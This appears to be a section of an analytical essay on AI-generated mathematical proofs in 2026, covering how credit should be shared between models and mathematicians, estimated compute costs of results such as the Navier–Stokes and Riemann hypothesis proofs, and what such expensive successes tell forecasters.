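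It is also odd to give a third of the credit to money, because any million dollars works as well as another, whereas a particular mathematician may be very hard to replace. A better test would compare each participant with an ordinary replacement. The hint was a rare contribution, however short, if almost no other number theorist would have supplied it. If most would have, the person who gave it deserves thanks but isn't exceptional.

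### Whether understanding is what deserves credit

All these calculations assume that credit is for the theorem, but the mathematician Bill Thurston disagreed. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes his answer to a student who doubted that ordinary people could contribute to mathematics: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, a proof that nobody understands is at best a starting point, and the people who make it understandable deserve much of the credit.

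Mathematicians have traditionally rewarded proving theorems more than explaining them. G. H. Hardy called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues that this attitude survived because it did little harm. People could rarely prove a difficult theorem without inventing good concepts, so the theorem was reliable evidence of good concepts, and it was much easier to judge than the concepts themselves.

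His own career illustrates the gap. He became known for solving a classical problem, the *K*(π, 1) conjecture, for a certain family of groups, but he thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted. One of them was the "magic ingredient" in his solution. When AI proves theorems without producing comparable concepts, a theorem is no longer good evidence that someone has created any.

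Liu ranks people who understand and explain a solution above those who solve the problem with AI, and puts both far above those who build the tools. Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on explaining, refereeing and working results into the standard theory. He sees a correct proof as an early stage of a process that ends when the result reaches textbooks in its natural form.

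The weakest point of this view is that AI may take over explanation too. Weinreich observes that Tao's blog post explaining the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture reported thoughts that AI had generated, as Tao himself disclosed. He likens someone in this role to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but nobody would admire the result. If explanation deserves the credit and models explain well, much of the credit would again go to models.

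Weinreich also doubts that reading can replace writing. He argues that mathematicians best understand the work they have written up themselves, and that checking thousands of AI-generated papers sounds boring rather than prestigious. This is a good objection to the hope that mathematicians will make careers of explanation instead. It is less convincing against Thurston, who was talking about the purpose of mathematics, not who gets to do it.

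Another reply is that a proof has to exist before anyone can explain it. The people who shortened Alpöge's Lean code and drafted a guide to it could start only because a complete proof existed. A theorem also has some value before anyone understands it, because other mathematicians can stop looking for counterexamples and can use it in their own proofs. Crediting only the explanation would leave out the person or model that ended a search of many decades.

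Thurston is persuasive about what the profession should reward, and Tao's advice to pay more attention to explanation seems sensible whether or not AI keeps improving. But neither is evidence of what a model can do, because an excellent explanation adds to human understanding without changing how the model found the proof.

### How credit distorts judgments of ability

Readers tend to judge a model's ability by how much credit it gets for a new theorem, so misleading credit leads them to misjudge the model. The model in the earlier example succeeds in 20% of attempts with a mathematician's hint and in 0.2% without it. If reports credit only the model, readers will expect it to solve similar problems on its own about 20% of the time, rather than 0.2%. If reports credit only the mathematician, readers will miss that the model can do nearly all of the work after one good hint, and that it occasionally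 succeeds without one.

Bubeck's phrase "very little human input" risks crediting the agents with human decisions, since OpenAI's own account later listed many made by its staff. TNW reports him saying that the team couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics because nobody on it had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. That is a reasonable defense for crediting the agents with the technical argument, but not with the decisions that guided them towards it.

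Naming Buckmaster as lead author of the proposed paper could have caused the opposite mistake. Readers who saw his name first might have thought he had done the work with some help from a model, when the model had found the proof before he knew of it. Still, it would have been generous to name him, and he might have explained the proof better than anyone at OpenAI could.

Honors and evidence of the model's ability therefore need separate records. A committee can reasonably give a prize to the people who developed the strategy or explained the proof. But neither a prize nor Claude's signature on the invariant subspace paper shows how often the model succeeds.

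## What a costly success tells a forecaster

A proof that costs millions of dollars might give early warning of what much cheaper systems will soon be able to do. This assumes that later models will achieve cheaply whatever a model achieves today at great expense. But an expensive success might stay expensive, and the warning would then be a false alarm. A model might also cheaply solve a problem that no system had solved at any price, without an earlier expensive run to warn forecasters.

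### What the results of 2026 cost

| Date in 2026 | Result | Model | Estimated cost | Human role | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| May 20 | Unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | under $100 | Chose a set of problems, checked the proof | Rybin, from the length of a summary |
| July 19 | Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | not disclosed | Alpöge used the model, extent unclear | none |
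| August 1 | Ten results | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | $200 each | Helped with manuscripts and Lean | OpenAI, at an older model's prices |
| September | Two of 68 Erdős problems | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | $10,000 each | None during the runs | Adamczewski and Bloom, from the cost of the main run |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes | Internal OpenAI model | $6.5 million | Directed the agents | OpenAI's token count at GPT-6 Astra's price |
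| October 6 | 372 results | Unreleased OpenAI model | $100 to $1,000 each | Mostly a single prompt | Leech and colleagues, from hours of computing |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models | not disclosed | Alpöge chose key ideas | none |

The amounts are only loosely comparable. The Erdős figure includes failed attempts at other problems, for example, while the October figure covers only successes.

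Costs do not fall from the top of the table to the bottom. The unit distance result was among the cheapest and came first, and the $6.5 million result followed less than four months later. The problems differ so much in difficulty that their costs can't show a trend. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no earlier model had solved the unit distance problem at a higher cost. Spending $1 million on it with an older model might have given forecasters a warning, but they can get such warnings only for problems on which someone spends the money.

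There is no cost estimate to compare for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment argues that the computing is central to understanding how the proof was possible, and that a $200-a-month subscription would not have been enough. That may well be right, but without a figure from Alpöge or Anthropic, nobody can say whether the proof cost thousands of dollars or millions. Alpöge used internal models, according to djbinder, so even a token count would not give a definite price.

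### The estimate for the unit distance result

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. A rescaled grid does better, with *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*, but *C*/log log *n* approaches zero for large *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as *n* grows.

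In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had found arrangements that do, for infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the exponent can be 1.014. The best known upper limit is 4/3, so the exact answer is still open. The model was general-purpose and had no harness for searching through proof strategies, and OpenAI had given it a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof.

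Rybin estimates the cost from the model's working, of which OpenAI published a summary:

1. The summary is 120 pages long.
2. If the full working was 20 times as long, it filled 2,400 pages.
3. That is at most 1 to 2 million tokens.
4. At $50 per million tokens, the highest cost of running a model that Rybin knew of, 2 million tokens cost $100.

At the price he gives for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million, the same tokens would cost $540.

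The weakest step is the assumption that the full working was 20 times as long as the summary. If it was 100 times as long, the estimate rises to $500 even at the lower price. The summary may also leave out work by parallel copies of the model that didn't contribute to the proof. So $100 is a rough estimate for one successful piece of reasoning, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

It also leaves out any failed attempts at other problems in the collection. A hundred failures at $100 each would raise the total to about $10,000, still far less than the Navier–Stokes proof cost.

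### Problems that later models tried again

The early-warning claim is easier to test when different models try the same problems. The longest record of such attempts comes from Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI publishes two of them as samples and tests models on the other 48.

For each model, the table compares the share of problems it solved in one run with the share that at least one model had solved by then. The second figure pools many runs, so it roughly indicates what a forecaster could have learned by spending more.

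| | GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, early 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved in a single run | 13% | 31% | 97.6% |
| Ever solved by any model | 19% | 35% | 100% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* provides the figures for 2025, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* provides those for early 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September models had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

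Successes that had been rare became routine. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, various models had solved 13 of the problems between them, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those in one run. So the next strong model was likely to solve a problem that at least one earlier model had solved.

However, the pooled figure was much too low as a forecast of the total. Earlier models had together solved 19% of the problems, but the next leading model solved 31%. The 35% was an even worse guide to the 97.6% reached a few months later. Four of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solutions were to problems that no model had solved before, so forecasters had no earlier success on those problems to go by.

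More runs of GPT-5 Pro, the older model, would probably not have helped much. Epoch AI ran it twice, once on the ChatGPT website and once in Epoch's own harness. It solved six problems each time, four of them in both runs, for a total of eight. If it were equally likely to solve every problem it could solve at all, this overlap would suggest that there were about nine such problems (6 × 6 ÷ 4). The true number is probably somewhat higher, because some problems are harder and the model rarely solves them, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run.

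Leaked solutions probably don't explain the improvement up to early 2026. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI has never seen. After a model solved a problem by one contributor, Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Another contributor, Jay Pantone, noted that models had solved his two problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, so some scores overstate the models' understanding.

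The September score is not perfectly comparable with the earlier 31% because it comes from a revised version of the tier. No whole number of correct answers out of 48 gives 97.6%, so the revised version probably has fewer problems (41 correct out of 42 would fit). This change can explain at most a small part of the rise.

The Tier 4 results also don't include costs, and GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro both use a lot of compute. The results therefore show that occasional successes became regular. That is close to the early-warning claim, but it doesn't establish that expensive successes became cheap.

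### An open problem solved first with help

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate benchmark of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The first to be solved was about hypergraphs, which are collections of points and chosen groups of those points. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, wanted hypergraphs with as many points as possible that avoid a certain pattern. An easy version required 64 points and at most 20 groups, which people already knew how to construct. The next version required 66 points, which nobody knew how to construct. The full problem required a general method that beats the known constructions by a constant factor.

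Brian had posed the conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019. According to *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to solve it, and an expert would need an estimated one to three months. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with first eliciting a solution, from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Geby Jaff with eliciting one shortly afterwards.

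A reader called this "Clever Hans territory", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Epoch AI's later tests of six models are good evidence against this. Three of them, including the ordinary version of GPT-5.4, solved the problem in a general harness without Barreto and Price. If these three had simply looked up the published solution, the other three would probably have found it too. Epoch AI did not check whether the successful models could also write a self-contained proof of the general result.

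This case supports the claim that other models soon repeat a difficult first success. But the first success was almost useless as a warning, because models that could solve the problem without expert help already existed when Barreto and Price announced it.

Nobody has published a cheap repetition of the most expensive result. Williams (2026) describes Alpöge and Buckmaster's November result as stronger than OpenAI's in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But OpenAI's proof was public by then, and without a cost figure, the November result can't show whether such proofs have become cheaper.

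### Better models, cheaper tokens and better harnesses

With failures included, the average cost of a solution is

cost per solution = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

A better model usually raises the success rate or reaches the same rate with fewer tokens. A price cut changes only the price per token. A better harness can raise the success rate or save tokens, for instance by stopping hopeless attempts early. The table shows an invented example with all three changes.

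| | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Success rate | Cost per solution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 4 million | $50 | 1% | $20,000 |
| With a better model | 4 million | $50 | 10% | $2,000 |
| And cheaper tokens | 4 million | $25 | 10% | $1,000 |
| And a better harness | 2 million | $25 | 10% | $500 |

The cost falls by a factor of 40, but the better model accounts for only a factor of 10. Someone who sees just the first and last costs might credit the model with the whole reduction.

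The causes have different consequences. A price cut makes every problem cheaper by the same proportion, but it does not help with a problem that the model has practically no chance of solving. A better model may make such problems solvable. A better harness can improve existing models, so the cost can fall suddenly without a new model release.

Google DeepMind's comparison of two versions of Gemini Deep Think is the clearest measurement of the effect of better models, separate from changes in price. The newer version needed about a hundredth of the compute to get the same score on the same olympiad-style problems. The comparison measured compute rather than dollars, so prices didn't affect the result. Token prices can rise even as models improve, and a token from GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much as one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

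Most reported falls in cost are harder to interpret. Between the June and October rounds of First Proof, the cost of running OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36, while the number of problems it answered correctly rose by two. But the problems were different, and GPT-6 Astra had replaced GPT-5.5 Pro.

Lower token prices may explain the whole fall in the bill. If the organizers paid $270 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro in June, the price Rybin gives, and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in October, the price per token fell by 81% but the bill fell by only 69%. Astra would then have used about two thirds more tokens than GPT-5.5 Pro. It did better, but the smaller bill wouldn't show that it needed less computing.

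The causes are even harder to separate in announcements of new theorems. A developer typically uses a new model, a new harness and a problem it has never tried before, and then publishes one cost or none. OpenAI's August estimate applied an old model's prices to a new model, and the company changed the model partway through the Navier–Stokes run. To separate the causes, developers would have to run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one, and report the tokens used. Epoch AI did part of this in its hypergraph test by keeping the harness the same.

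If an AI system repeated the unit distance proof in 2027 with little compute, that would also be weak evidence of progress, because the proof may have been in its training data. Unpublished problems like those in Tier 4 are much better for measuring progress.

### How much warning there might be

Cutting the Navier–Stokes cost from $6.5 million to $650, a factor of 10,000, would take four years if costs fell tenfold every year. It would take one year if they fell a hundredfold every six months, as the compute did between the two versions of Deep Think. Olympiad problems may be a poor guide to research, so this range is only an illustration.

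The results that use the most compute will probably also become more impressive. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, newer models generally gained more from a large compute budget than older ones. Runs that use little compute may therefore match last year's high-compute results but still fall short of this year's.

Ordinary mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that authors acknowledged using it in 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6%. Some of the rise may come from more honest reporting, since the Leiden Declaration asked authors in June to disclose their tools.

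### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, shortly after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that olympiad contestants average an hour and a half per problem while good research takes months or years, and he listed obstacles such as long-term planning. He added that some or all of these obstacles might be solved soon. Alpöge announced the proof 16 months later.

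In 2026, forecasters were still predicting a date years too late. Mowshowitz reports that the expected date on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 one week before the announcement. He warns that many people don't update their old predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

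Forecasters who expected a proof in 2035 had not necessarily ruled out 2026. If the daily chance of a proof were constant and the total chance reached 50% in 2035, any 40-day period would have nearly a 1% chance of producing one. A forecaster with that view would have been unlucky but not necessarily unreasonable. Claude did much worse when asked about a 40-day window, giving a probability of 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At a constant rate of 0.05% every 40 days, the total chance of a proof would take about 150 years to reach 50%. Mowshowitz says Claude's biggest error was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

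OpenAI's bound of 7/8 on zeta zeros, released on October 6, was a warning, and probably an expensive one to produce. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof came 45 days after the bound. The Metaculus forecast had moved in the right direction since July, but by much too little.

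Prediction markets may then have moved too far. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In about a week, the implied chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money market. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low and the odds for 2029 and later are still too low. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that AI could settle P versus NP, but the two problems need different mathematics, and nobody knows how close existing methods are to an answer.

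Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, considers the Riemann proof a more important sign than earlier results. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people had named this problem as a warning sign long in advance, whereas the earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. That is a good reason to give the proof more weight. But because Alpöge guided the work, it is better evidence of what experts will soon be able to do with AI than of what AI will do unassisted.

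### What to ask about an expensive result

A forecaster learns most from a success when the problem was harder than any AI had solved before. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes a famous success that did not meet this condition. At the 2025 olympiad, AI systems solved five of the six problems. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A system could therefore have got the same score whether it had improved a good deal or not at all.

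Forecasters should also ask whether the proof needed a new theory. Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that by July even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. The unit distance proof is an example. Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians. A series of such successes is good evidence only about other problems that known techniques can solve. Epoch AI intends its list of open problems partly to show when a model develops new theory.

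Third, a forecaster should find out how often smaller budgets solve the same problem. After checking the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. Suppose a developer did this for a proof that cost $1 million. If runs with a $100,000 budget succeeded 20% of the time, the average cost of a solution would be $500,000, and somewhat better models might soon lower it much further. If repeated runs at $1 million nearly always failed, the first success would have been lucky, and a forecaster should expect the cost to take longer to fall. The developer should choose the budgets before seeing the results and include problems that its model failed to solve.

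Forecasters also need older models run on the same problems as new ones. First Proof plans its next round, with new problems, for the first half of January 2027. Running GPT-6 Astra on ten problems costs $36, so the organizers could easily afford to include it again alongside its successors. If Astra did better than it did in October, the new problems would probably be easier, whereas if only its successors beat its October result, the improvement would probably come from the models.
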